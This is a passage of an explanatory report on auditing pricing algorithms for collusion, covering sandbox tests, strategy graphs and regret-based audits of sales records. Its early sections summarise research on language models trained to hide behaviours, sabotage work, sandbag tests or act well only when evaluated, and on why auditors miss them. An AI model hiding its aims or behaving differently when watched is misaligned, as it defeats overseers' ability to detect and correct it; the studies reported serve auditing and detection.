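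AuditBench turned the idea into a standard test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

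| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5 percent |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0 percent |
| Conversation, plus many prompts asking the model to write the user's next message | 53.2 percent |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose first words were already fixed | 51.6 percent |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3 percent |

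In the three most successful methods, a second AI model wrote the varied inputs. These methods worked well partly because a model may reveal in an unusual format what it has learned to hide in conversation. For example, when the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. That gave the auditor the idea of comparing how the model treated different people. Success had been rare, but the auditor then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. An auditor of a pricing model might similarly have it write the market history as well as the price, and see what kind of rival it invents.

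The auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2 percent of the time with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training. With the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An authority usually won't know which kind of model it is auditing, so it cannot rule out a hidden aim just because a method that found one in another model finds nothing.

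The ten guesses also make the task easier than a real audit, because a competition authority with ten theories about the bookseller's model, one of them correct, would still have to find out which one. These behaviours all came from narrow, deliberate training, and may leave clearer traces than an aim that emerges from general training. The economists who found the aversion to price wars in GPT-4 do not know which part of its training produced it.

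### Human auditors and rare behaviour

People still seem to notice things that AI auditors miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, mainly in programming tasks. They mixed these with two harmless versions and gave all five to an AI auditor, which produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

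The AI auditor's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had also recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements that they intended it, and had usually rated those conversations correctly. But they were easy to miss among thousands of others, many of which showed minor misbehaviour unrelated to sabotage. The human researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

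The same could easily happen with prices, since a rare week of punishment hardly changes an average. But the saboteurs were an easy case, because nobody had trained them to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies a harder case, models that deliberately do badly on tests, and reports that AI auditors "still suffer from severe limitations". Sheshadri and colleagues note that those models' outputs alone were not enough to identify them.

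These results seem to conflict on whether access to a model's internals helps. It was important in the game that Marks and colleagues designed, but the best tools in AuditBench needed only inputs and outputs. This is partly because the AI auditor in AuditBench, a small model, often failed to use what it saw. For example, when it audited a model that secretly wrote fake solutions to programming problems, one tool showed it internal features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles. A better auditor might learn more from the same tool, so the AuditBench results are a poor reason for an authority to accept less access.

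### What interpretability can offer now

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. If researchers could use it to fully explain a large model, an auditor would no longer have to rely on the instruction, the notes or happening to ask the right questions. A version of Crane's argument would then hold, because the auditor could read the aim in the learned parameters instead of the code.

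*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a leading team, at Google DeepMind, moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical problems on which it can measure progress. A talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, mentions Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. It matters to auditors because a model with this ability could behave well only while they are watching.

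Researchers are also building tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI auditor one such tool, called an activation oracle, and the auditor did better with it than with conversation alone on 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours. The best methods that used only inputs and outputs were still more successful. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into text and has found evidence of internal "thoughts" that do not appear in its output. A reliable translation could therefore help auditors find what a pricing model's written plans leave out.

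In an audit of the bookseller's model, a translation would be a lead, like a line in the notes. Suppose the tool produces the phrase "the rival will retaliate" just before the model decides to keep the price at $15. The phrase could be a mistranslation, or it could describe something the model represents that has no effect on the price. The auditor could alter that part of the internal activity and see whether the price changes, much as Fish and colleagues tested the plans by replacing them. This requires access to the model's internals, which the bookseller doesn't have if it rents the model from a supplier.

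## Running the algorithm on chosen inputs

An auditor can run a pricing program and see what prices it sets without understanding its internals. Harrington expected authorities to rely on this kind of dynamic testing, because static testing would rarely work on the learning systems that matter most. The auditor can also test situations that have never arisen in the market, such as a sudden price cut by a rival that has not cut its price in years.

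### A test step by step

One option is to send made-up inputs to the bookseller's live system, through its website or an interface that the firm provides. But a system that is still learning may treat those inputs as real. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt give the example of repeated searches for one product, which software could interpret as growing interest and answer with a higher price. The alternative is sandboxing, which means running a copy of the system in an isolated setting where the authority controls every input. If the authority has the legal power to obtain a copy, a test could go like this:

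1. Copy the code, settings and learned parameters into the sandbox, and check that the copy reproduces prices the firm actually charged.
2. Freeze the learned parameters, so that the test does not change the pricing rule.
3. Choose a cost, a level of demand and a history of prices, run the program, and record its price.
4. Run it again with a different price for the rival and everything else the same.
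5. Continue for several simulated weeks, recording how far the program's price moves and for how long.
6. Repeat the test with other costs and levels of demand.

The fourth step is more informative than watching the market because only the rival's price changes in the sandbox. In the market, a change in wholesale prices could explain why both firms changed their own prices.

### What punishment looks like

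Suppose two programs can each charge $15 or $12, and each receives both firms' prices from the week before. One follows the punishing rule, which charges $12 after a week in which exactly one firm charged $12. The other matches the rival's last price. The auditor scripts the rival's prices. Both firms charge $15 before each test, and then the rival cuts its price to $12 for one week in one test and for two weeks in another.

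| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, one-week cut | $15 | $12 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Punishing program | $15 | $15 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Matching program | $15 | $15 | $12 | $15 | $15 |
| Rival, two-week cut | $15 | $12 | $12 | $15 | $15 |
| Punishing program | $15 | $15 | $12 | $15 | $15 |
| Matching program | $15 | $15 | $12 | $12 | $15 |

After the one-week cut, the matching program soon returns to $15, but the punishing program stays at $12 even after the rival has gone back to its old price. The auditor is looking for a price cut that outlasts the rival's.

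The same test could mislead the auditor about how the punishment ends. The punishing program returns to $15 after a week in which both firms charge $12. The scripted rival never charges $12 in the same week as the program, so the program would stay at $12 for as long as the script continued, and the punishment would look permanent. In the two-week test, both firms do charge $12 in the same week, and the punishing program returns to $15 a week before the matching one. An auditor who ran only the two-week test might therefore suspect the matching program instead.

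### Running the rivals' programs together

A script cannot show how two programs react to each other, so the auditor also needs to run both firms' programs in one sandbox. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt point out that this may rule out using one firm's own computers, because the authority has to control both programs at once.

A stand-in for the rival's program may not be good enough, because Q-learning programs lose most of their gain from collusion when they face a new partner, as in the 2020 simulations. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute such breakdowns to overfitting: the programs adapt to their training partner rather than to rivals in general. An auditor who tested the bookseller's program against a stand-in could therefore find competitive prices even though the two real programs kept prices high.

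Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that programs given only their own past prices as input could keep prices high after being matched with a new rival. An auditor would learn nothing about such a program by varying the rival's price, because the program does not receive it. The program also could not punish a rival for undercutting it, so it is doubtful whether its high prices would count as collusion in Harrington's sense.

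An auditor who has both frozen programs can map how they respond to every possible pair of prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, call this map a strategy graph. Each point is a pair of last week's prices, and an arrow leads from it to the pair the programs charge next. In the two-price market, the graph has four points. If both programs follow the punishing rule, the two points with unequal prices lead to "both low", which leads to "both high", where prices stay. If both programs always charge the low price, all four points lead straight to "both low". Punishment therefore appears as a bottleneck, a point that prices pass through before returning to "both high".

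Eschenbaum and Meylahn checked this idea on all 101 equilibria of a market with two firms and three prices, where each map has nine points. For each map they counted how many points had a path through the busiest bottleneck. The count was 1 in every equilibrium they classed as competitive and between 5 and 8 in every fully collusive one. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices and found a correlation of 0.67 between the bottleneck count and the gain from collusion. An auditor can use this method without knowing the costs, the demand or even which prices are high.

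The method also cannot detect firms that keep prices high by threatening to charge the low price forever. This threat could sustain a higher price in 27 of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, but it creates no path back to the high price, so there is no bottleneck to find. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that learned rules rarely work this way, but a programmer could easily write one that does. They also have no general cutoff for how large a bottleneck is suspicious, and recommend the method only for deciding where to look more closely.

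The auditor could also repeat the forced one-period price changes from the earlier simulations, but the results need a baseline. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* repeatedly tested learning sellers by switching one of them to the price that would earn it the most immediate profit. About 41 percent of these switches were unprofitable early in training, when prices were still close to the competitive level, and about 36 percent were unprofitable later, when some sellers had learned to protect high prices with punishment. An unprofitable switch is therefore weak evidence of collusion by itself, because a seller that already charges a competitive price has little to gain from changing it.

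### Too many inputs and a changing program

There are only 225 price histories to test when two firms each choose among 15 prices and the algorithm remembers one week. The number rises to about 130 trillion with three firms and a four-week memory, before counting different costs and levels of demand.

Harrington replies that the auditor needs to vary only the inputs relevant to the suspected property. To find out how a program responds to a rival, the auditor may only need to vary the rival's price under a representative sample of other conditions. Testing 15 prices under each of 20 combinations of cost and demand would take 300 runs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn add that learning systems also have to deal with enormous numbers of histories, so these systems probably use simplified histories, which an auditor could use too.

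Random sampling detects common behaviour reliably but often misses rare behaviour. If a program punishes its rival in 1 percent of conditions, 300 randomly chosen tests have about a 5 percent chance of missing it. If it does so in one condition out of 10,000, the chance of missing it is 97 percent. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) make this objection in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, citing the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Likewise, tests can't show that a program never punishes its rival unless the auditor can test every condition or prove from the code that the remaining ones don't matter.

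If a system keeps learning, the auditor can test stored versions from several dates. Harrington thinks such a system may constantly change in small ways but still respond to rivals in much the same way, and these tests would show whether it does. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt say that firms using automated decisions often have good reasons to keep the necessary data, such as monitoring performance and training new versions. But testing a frozen copy does not show what the system would learn next, so the auditor could let a second copy keep learning in the sandbox and compare the two.

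The test conditions may also be unlike any the program encounters in business. A network trained on rivals' prices between $13 and $16 may respond strangely to a price of $3, and that response would be weak evidence of how it normally competes. The auditor can reduce this problem by using data from real weeks in the firm's records and changing only the rival's price, by a plausible amount.

Software can also behave differently during a test. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, diesel cars detected official tests and reduced their pollution only during them. Hartline and colleagues warn that a firm could hide collusion from a dynamic test in a similar way. An auditor can make this harder by mixing test inputs with real ones and including exact copies of past inputs. If the frozen program's prices for the copies differ from the recorded prices, the firm has to explain why. These measures do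 not help if the program colludes only in response to a rare signal that the auditor never sends.

### When the opponent studies the program

A program's price can depend heavily on the opponent the auditor chooses. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, tested three frozen Q-learning programs from earlier studies against a strategic seller. This seller first varied its own price and recorded how the program responded. With 25 possible prices, it needed at most 1,753 price changes to map every situation it could reach. It then calculated which sequence of prices would serve it best.

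The researchers illustrate the results with hotel rooms that cost €50 each to supply. The program that Calvano and colleagues designed charged the following prices against three different opponents:

| Opponent | Opponent's price | Program's price |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges its cost | €50 | €50 |
| Strategic seller maximising its own profit | €82 | €91 |
| Strategic seller maximising the average of both profits | €83 | €83 |

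Rocher and colleagues were studying markets, but their results also matter for audits. An auditor who tested the program only against the opponent that charges its cost would conclude that the program prices competitively. The same program charges €83 or €91 against an opponent whose strategy leads it to those prices. An auditor should therefore test a program against several opponents, including one that searches for ways to raise both firms' prices.

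This weakness may be common. Rocher and colleagues expect that if a program copies its rival's last move, the rival could easily lead it into stable high prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) concludes that the learning programs it tested appear easy to fool. The strategic seller has a reason to share the gains, because the other firm would probably change or switch off a program that kept losing money.

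The audit's result also depends on whose program the auditor examines. The exploited program has an ordinary instruction to maximise its own profit, and its owner may not know it is being exploited. The strategic seller's code contains a formula for the average of both firms' profits. Crane's regulator could find that kind of aim by reading the objective function, and Rocher and colleagues suggest that authorities consider restricting it. But a strategic seller that maximises only its own profit also raises prices, and a regulator reading its formula would see nothing suspicious.

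### What a program does and what it is for

Even a complete record of a program's prices would not reveal its objective function, because many objective functions recommend the same prices. Some differ only trivially, such as profit in dollars and profit in cents. Others look quite different. Suppose a programmer assigns a number, F, to every situation and changes the weekly reward to:

```
new reward = profit + d × F(next situation) − F(present situation)
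```

Here d is again the discount factor. The first week's reward gains d × F for the situation in week 2. The second week's reward loses F for that same situation, and discounting multiplies the loss by d, so the two amounts cancel. The same happens every week, leaving only the F subtracted for the starting situation. This lowers every pricing rule's total by the same amount, so the rule that was best before is still best.

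In the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high against a rival that punishes undercutting was worth 80, and undercutting was worth 78.4. If F is 10 when both firms charged the high price last week and zero otherwise, both values fall by 10, to 70 and 68.4, and the program still does best by keeping its price high.

The new formula gives the program a bonus of 9 whenever both firms charge the high price, which looks like an instruction to collude. With an F of −10, it would contain a penalty for high prices and look like a safeguard. Neither the bonus nor the penalty changes the best pricing rule. The auditor therefore cannot work out the formula from the prices, and could draw the wrong conclusion from part of the formula. This result assumes that the program finds the best rule, and a program that learns imperfectly may end up with different prices after such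 a change.

An auditor can distinguish some objectives by changing a program's inputs. Suppose a program has always charged $15 and one of its inputs is an estimate of the rival's cost. If the auditor raises that estimate but keeps the rival's price the same, a program that maximises the two firms' combined profit may change its price, because the rival now earns less on each sale. A program that maximises only its own firm's profit this week would still charge $15.

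The rule a regulator enforces determines whether it needs to know a program's behaviour or its objective. Harrington's ban concerns how a program responds to rivals, so behaviour is enough, while Crane's approach requires the objective. A regulator that wants to predict prices under new conditions also needs to know something about the learned objective, since "maximise profit" and "charge a dollar less than the rival" may both fit every test but predict different prices when the rival holds a clearance sale. But it does not need to choose between formulas that recommend the same prices under all conditions. Where liability depends on what a firm intended, as in attempted monopolisation, the firm's documents are likely to be better evidence than either its formula or its prices.

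### How much access an auditor needs

Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare what auditors can learn from different parts of an AI system. For the bookseller's network, their comparison would look roughly like this:

| Access to | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps in the data, such as no weeks with a rival's price below $13 | Which of many possible rules the network learned |
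| Training procedure | The objective function and the learning method | How the finished network behaves |
| Untrained model | Which inputs it takes, such as the rival's prices | How it uses them |
| Trained model, inputs and outputs only | Its price in any situation tested | How it arrives at the price, and what the developers intended |
| Trained model, including its parameters | The same, plus its internal calculations | What the developers intended |

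An auditor who can only run a system on inputs and observe its outputs has black-box access. Cen and Alur compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts. They think it is often enough to check whether a system meets a standard. The firm also reveals less of its technology, and the authority can reuse the test after the firm changes its software. Cen and Alur also warn that an auditor cannot infer much about a system's behaviour from its training procedure, which includes the objective function. This warning is close to the opposite of Crane's third premise.

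Black-box tests cannot establish why the developers built the system as they did or whether they took reasonable care. To answer such questions, Cen and Alur recommend also giving auditors limited access to the training data and procedure. They cite Facebook's formula for inferring users' preferences, which gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like" and unintentionally amplified emotional content. An outside test might have detected the amplification, but the formula showed which choice had caused it.

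The results of black-box tests are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice only if the firm supplies the program it really uses, the test conditions resemble the market, and the program does not respond to signs of a test. The last condition is particularly doubtful for language models that can recognise an evaluation. Cen and Alur reasonably contrast software with people, who can easily behave differently during an audit, but they go too far in treating the match as guaranteed.

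An authority also has to decide what to assume when the tests are inconclusive. Cen and Alur treat this as a choice of null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until there is strong enough evidence to reject it. If the authority presumes that the bookseller's program complies with the law, the firm has little reason to volunteer evidence, but if it presumes a violation, the firm has to supply enough evidence to clear itself. Either way, the authority should decide in advance how many properties to test. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a lawful program, 20 independent tests have a 64 percent chance of flagging it at least once.

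The number of queries may need a limit, because anyone who can make enough of them can reconstruct the program. The strategic seller in the Oxford study did this with fewer than 2,000 price changes, although real programs usually take many more inputs. An authority with limited queries could start with the weeks just after a rival's price cut, when punishing and competitive rules are most likely to differ.

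## Testing sales records instead of code

An authority may be able to audit a seller without obtaining its program. Hartline and colleagues (2024) propose checking the seller's records of prices and sales to find out whether its prices made sense for a competing seller with plausible costs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that past prices cannot show how the program would respond to situations that never arose. But an auditor can use them to estimate how much profit the seller gave up by charging what it did.

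In their 2024 paper, Hartline and colleagues argue against relying on source code because experts need a lot of time to scrutinise it, an inspection could leak the developer's trade secrets, and the code of a neural network reveals little about its behaviour. They also reject dynamic testing, mainly because nobody can try enough inputs. In his 2026 review of learning algorithms, Hartline adds that investigators would find no intent to collude in the code of the Q-learning programs that learned to keep prices high.

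### What a colluding seller gives up

In the earlier two-price market, each firm earns 8 a week when both charge the high price but could earn 10 that week by undercutting the other, so each gives up 2 a week. When both charge the low price, each earns 4 and would earn only 1 by charging more, so neither gives up anything. An auditor can therefore use sales records to distinguish these two cases, even though the objective function is the same in both.

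This comparison holds the rival's price fixed and ignores what the rival would do next. A patient seller whose rival punishes undercutting may be right to keep its price high, but its regret is still 2 a week. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they treat a seller as non-collusive if it comes close to the best response to current market conditions, including its rivals' current prices.

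The test would also detect the programs that got stuck at high prices in the simulations by Asker and colleagues. An authority would not have to determine whether such programs had learned to punish each other or had failed to learn.

### Calibrated regret

Calibrated regret, or swap regret, is the most extra profit per period that a seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. A replacement rule might turn every $10 into $8 and every $12 into $11, but it has to treat all the $10 weeks alike. As a formula:

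```
calibrated regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules s, of

    (1/T) × sum over periods t of
            { [s(p_t) − c] × x_t(s(p_t))  −  [p_t − c] × x_t(p_t) }
```

T is the number of periods, p_t is the price charged in period t, s(p_t) is the price that replaces it, and c is the cost of one unit. x_t(p) is the number of units the seller would have sold in period t at price p. The formula subtracts the actual profit from the profit after the replacement. The result is never negative, because one possible rule leaves every price unchanged. A program that is still learning will make mistakes, so the definition of non-collusion requires only that regret approach zero over time.

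Comparing the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned is too lenient a test. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers' products cost them 10 and 20 cents, and buyers value each product at anything from nothing to a dollar. The competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents. Suppose the second seller always charges 66 cents. The first can recognise buyers who value both products at 50 cents or less, and charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66. It earns about 17.8 cents per buyer, slightly more than the 17.7 cents it would earn from the best single price. But if it had replaced its 66-cent price with 60 cents, it would have earned about 19.1 cents, so its calibrated regret is positive.

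The first seller in this example has private information about its customers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler measure can fail even without such information. One seller can lead a rival that uses a common type of learning program into charging high prices much of the time. Both earn more than they would under competition, and neither could have earned more by charging a single price.

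Calibrated regret still allows sellers to respond to what they know. Hotels in a business district can all charge more during the week, when demand is higher, and have no regret. The auditor only needs to know whether each price was a good one on the days the hotel charged it, not why the hotels' prices rise together.

### The problem of the seller's cost

Suppose the bookseller charges $10 for a paperback and sells 5 copies a week, and at $8 it would have sold 7. If each copy costs c, its regret is:

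```
(8 − c) × 7  −  (10 − c) × 5  =  6 − 2c
```

The lower price would have brought in $6 more, but the shop would have had to buy two more copies. Regret is therefore positive whenever c is below $3. If the true cost is $1, the shop earned $45 when it could have earned $49, so its regret is $4 a week. If the cost is $3, the shop earns $35 at either price, so its regret is zero.

The auditor may not know the seller's cost, so the test considers a range of plausible costs and favors the seller by using the one with the lowest regret. With a range of $0.50 to $2, the lowest regret is $2 a week, and the bookseller fails if the threshold is below that. With a range of $0.50 to $4, the lowest regret is zero and the bookseller passes, even though its true cost is $1.

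A seller's prices are harder to justify when it charges several, because the same cost has to account for all of them. Suppose that in every second week the bookseller charges $6 and sells 9 copies, when it would have sold 6 at $8. Its regret in those weeks is 3c − 6, so the $6 price makes sense only if the cost c is at most $2, while the $10 price makes sense only if the cost is at least $3. The average regret is lowest at a cost of $2, where it is $1 a week. This reasoning depends on the cost staying the same throughout the audit, as it does in the 2024 model.

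### Why the seller has to experiment

The bookseller's ordinary records show that it sold 5 copies at $10, but not that it would have sold 7 at $8. To find that out, the program has to charge $8 in some weeks, chosen at random. If the manager lowered the price only in quiet weeks, the records would understate how well the book sells at $8.

For each period, the seller therefore logs the probability with which the program chose each price, the price it charged, and the number of units sold. Suppose that each week the program has a 90 percent chance of charging $10 and a 10 percent chance of charging $8, and that 7 units sell in each $8 week. To estimate weekly sales at $8, the auditor divides 7 by 0.1, which gives 70, and enters 70 for each $8 week and zero for each $10 week. About one week in ten has an entry of 70, so the average is about 7, the correct figure. According to Hartline and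 colleagues, the seller can use cryptography to convince the regulator that the program drew its prices with the stated probabilities.

A developer can add such experiments to an existing program by having it sometimes pick a price at random. If there are 20 possible prices and each needs a probability of at least 0.1 percent, the program has to do this in 2 percent of periods. For programs that still perform well when they skip a few random periods, this raises regret by at most 2 percent of the seller's maximum possible revenue per period.

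The larger cost is the amount of data. Dividing by a small probability makes the estimates jump around, so the auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and passes the seller only if the total is at most twice the target. A seller that experiments too little will fail even if it competes. The 2024 paper proves that the following number of periods is enough:

```
T = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × P / r)² × (1/m + 1)²
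```

In this formula, k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, r is the target regret, m is the smallest probability of any price, and α is the accepted chance of a wrong result. With 10 prices, a target regret of 5 percent of the highest price, a minimum probability of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of error, T is about 6.8 billion. A bookseller that changed its price every hour would need more than 700,000 years to reach that total. Raising the minimum probability to 5 percent reduces T to about 290 million, but the program would then pick prices at random half the time.

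The formula gives a number that is always sufficient, but a better statistical method might need far less. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the requirement is large and recommends the test for online markets with very frequent transactions. Most shops cannot yet obtain the guarantee.

### Prices that the seller never tries

The original test requires the program to have some chance of choosing each possible price in every period. Hartline and colleagues object in the 2025 paper that sellers have ordinary reasons to avoid some prices. A shop may charge $2.99 but never $3.00. Their refined test estimates pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret compatible with the records.

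The test assumes that a seller never sells more by raising its price. Suppose the bookseller can charge $8, $9 or $10 but has never tried $9. It sells 7 copies at $8 and would sell 6 at $9, but the auditor knows only that it would sell at most 7 at $9. At a cost of $1 per copy, the true regret in the $10 weeks is $4, because $8 is the best price and earns $49. The auditor has to allow that the profit at $9 could be as high as $56, so the pessimistic regret in those weeks is $11. The bookseller could correct this by occasionally charging $9. For the shop that avoids $3.00, the untested price matters little, because charging it instead of $2.99 could add at most a cent per sale.

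Hartline and colleagues prove that no test that reliably fails sellers with high regret can be more lenient than this. They also show that if the program changes its behaviour slowly enough, the auditor can count how often it charged each price over a stretch of time instead of using the logged probabilities. Nobody has yet designed a test to confirm from the data that a program changes slowly enough.

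### A 10-cent product that passes for a 30-cent one

The 2025 paper also tests how much the auditor needs to know about costs. Two Q-learning programs without memory, each given the correct cost, set prices in the market where the products cost 10 and 20 cents. In 100 runs of a million periods each, the programs usually settled on 60 and 65 cents, compared with 50 and 55 cents in the most profitable competitive outcome.

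The auditor estimated the first seller's regret at about 1.2 cents per period using its true cost of 10 cents, but at only about 0.3 cents using an assumed cost of 30 cents. If the threshold is 0.6 cents, the seller fails when the auditor knows that its cost is close to 10 cents but passes when 30 cents is plausible. This ignores the margin of error, which would be far larger than the threshold after only a million periods. More data would not solve the problem, because even an auditor who knew exactly how much the seller would have sold at every price would find little regret at an assumed cost of 25 cents.

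In this experiment, the programs arrived on their own at prices that would be reasonable for a product with higher costs. No one had given them false cost figures, which makes the result more worrying than false bookkeeping would be.

Hartline and colleagues suggest applying two doctrines of American antitrust law. Failing the audit would be a *per se* violation, so the authority would not have to prove any effect on the market. Deciding which costs are plausible would fall under the "rule of reason", which requires a closer look at the business. They also suggest requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter. Code inspection, which the test was meant to replace, is useful here because an auditor who cannot interpret a neural network may still be able to read the cost in its settings and compare it with the bookseller's invoices.

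### Would low regret keep prices down?

In the 2026 review, Hartline argues for requiring pricing programs to achieve vanishing swap regret, which he adopts as the definition of competitive behaviour. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and known algorithms achieve it with a reasonable amount of computation. If all sellers meet it, their pattern of prices approaches an equilibrium of a market that lasts for a single period. Threats don't work in such a market because there is no later period in which to carry them out.

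This leaves open how high the equilibrium prices are. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that, in a symmetric version of the two-seller market used in the 2020 simulations, programs with vanishing swap regret will in the long run almost always charge within two price steps of the competitive price. Each program learns to avoid prices that have nearly always earned less than some other price. Once both have dropped the highest prices, the next-highest ones start to earn less than lower prices, so the programs drop those too, and so on. The same process removes prices that are too low.

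Nisan and Zerah also confirm that avoiding the simpler kind of regret is not enough, because programs that do as well as the best single price can still reach arbitrarily high prices if customers have to buy from one of the two sellers. The positive result doesn't cover Q-learning programs that value future profits, because they can learn to accept lower profits today in return for high prices later.

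The guarantee requires every seller to have low regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which only one of two sellers uses a low-regret learning program. The other picks prices at random with fixed probabilities, so it cannot react to its rival or threaten it. If the random seller often charges very high prices, the learning program raises its own, and the random seller profits by occasionally undercutting it. Numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74 percent of the monopoly price. Both sellers benefit, and with suitable probabilities neither could gain by switching to another program.

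The 2025 paper replies that the random seller would have high calibrated regret and fail the audit. That is correct, but it means punishing a seller for a strategy that ignores its rival. Aaron Roth, one of the computer scientists behind the result, told Quanta Magazine that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", and that "historically, that hasn't been illegal". Hartline would ban all pricing algorithms that lack the no-swap-regret property. He does not consider Roth's example collusion, which he says is "a two-way thing".

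### A duty to maximise today's profit

Hartline's ban would create a new legal duty. Liability under current law depends on an agreement, so a seller may legally choose poor prices or keep no record of its program's probabilities. Hartline and colleagues think the duty would be light, because good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use a bad one. But the bookseller's three-line program, which charges at least $12 whatever customers are willing to pay, could easily fail the test, and its manager may have chosen it because it was cheap and easy to understand.

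Competent sellers could fail the test too. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, point out that it equates competition with maximising short-run profit. A firm may charge less than the price that maximises short-run profit to win customers or gain experience, or charge more when a backlog of orders would raise its future costs. If the bookseller sells the first volume of a series cheaply so that readers will buy the rest, its records for that volume will show regret. An auditor could ignore cases in which a higher price would have earned more, since they don't suggest collusion, but the firm with the backlog could still fail. Allowing firms to count future profits would help that firm, but it could also let colluding firms pass, because they could count the future benefit of not provoking a rival.

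Chassang and Ortner propose a related safeguard, a "pricing wrapper" placed around the firm's own program. The wrapper receives the program's recommended price and usually follows it if doing so has been profitable. If the records show that another price would have earned more, the wrapper moves towards that price. The authority does not have to understand or approve the program. A wrapper could prevent high prices instead of detecting them afterwards. However, its guarantees also hold only in the long run, and it has the same difficulty with firms that price for the future.

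Some proposed laws would instead cut off communication between pricing algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a complete ban on implicit communication would also prevent useful learning. In their simplified example, one action earns 0.5 in each of the first 50 rounds and loses 1 in each of the next 50. A second loses 1 in each of the first 50 and earns 1 in each of the next 50, and a third always earns nothing. No single action earns more than zero in total, but a program with no swap regret earns at least 25, because it has to switch as conditions change. They prove that, similarly, in some games between two learning programs, at least one program benefits from information in the other's behaviour, even though each sees only its own results.

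The example is a worst case, so it does not show how much information passes between programs in real markets, but it does count against a blanket ban. Hartline and colleagues would rather have authorities test data from programs in use, offer a safe harbour to those that pass, and look harder at shared suppliers and flows of sensitive data. A safe harbour seems easier to justify than a ban on programs that fail the test, because a seller that failed could still show that it had priced for the long run or had used a crude program.

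### A test that ignores the aim

Unlike Crane's regulator, an auditor who uses calibrated regret ignores the objective function. A program written to maximise the combined profit of both booksellers would pass if its prices happened to be competitive, while one written to maximise only its owner's profit would fail if it kept prices too high. The auditor also can't tell from the result what the manager wanted.

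The test evaluates only one run of the program, not the program as a whole. In the 2025 paper's example, a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. Hartline and colleagues defend this result, arguing that no test based only on observable data could evaluate the algorithm itself. To examine the unused program, an authority would have to obtain it.

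## What authorities can demand and what they have examined

Competition authorities can already compel firms to hand over pricing software, but they have rarely had to read it to decide a case. When the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt published their joint study in 2019, they knew of only a few cases in which anyone had analysed an algorithm's inner workings. Their overview of how to do such an analysis is still the fullest official account, although they called it mostly anticipatory.

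### How an investigation would proceed

An authority in France or Germany can send a firm written requests for information, search its premises and interview its staff. Written requests are hard to draft because the authority may not yet know enough about the software to be precise, and a vague request can bring in large amounts of useless data. The French and German authorities therefore suggest sending several requests in succession.

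An investigation of the bookseller might start with the software's role in the business. Investigators could ask why and when the firm adopted it, who is responsible for it, whether an outside company supplied it, and whether competitors use the same supplier. They could also ask whether the software changes prices by itself or only recommends them, and how often employees overrule it.

The authority can then ask for particular documents, including the specifications that managers gave the developers, pseudocode (an outline of the program in plain language), user guides, logs, and reports of tests and debugging. Test reports could be especially revealing, because they might show that the developers ran the program against an imitation of the rival's and noted that both prices rose. The firm could then hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the increase.

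An authority that wants the source code may need more than the latest version. The two authorities suggest asking for a copy of the firm's whole code repository, including past versions, side branches and the programmers' comments. The dates of changes can matter as much as the code. If the bookseller and its rival each added a line in the same week to stop undercutting the other, the authority would have a good reason to ask what their managers had discussed that week.

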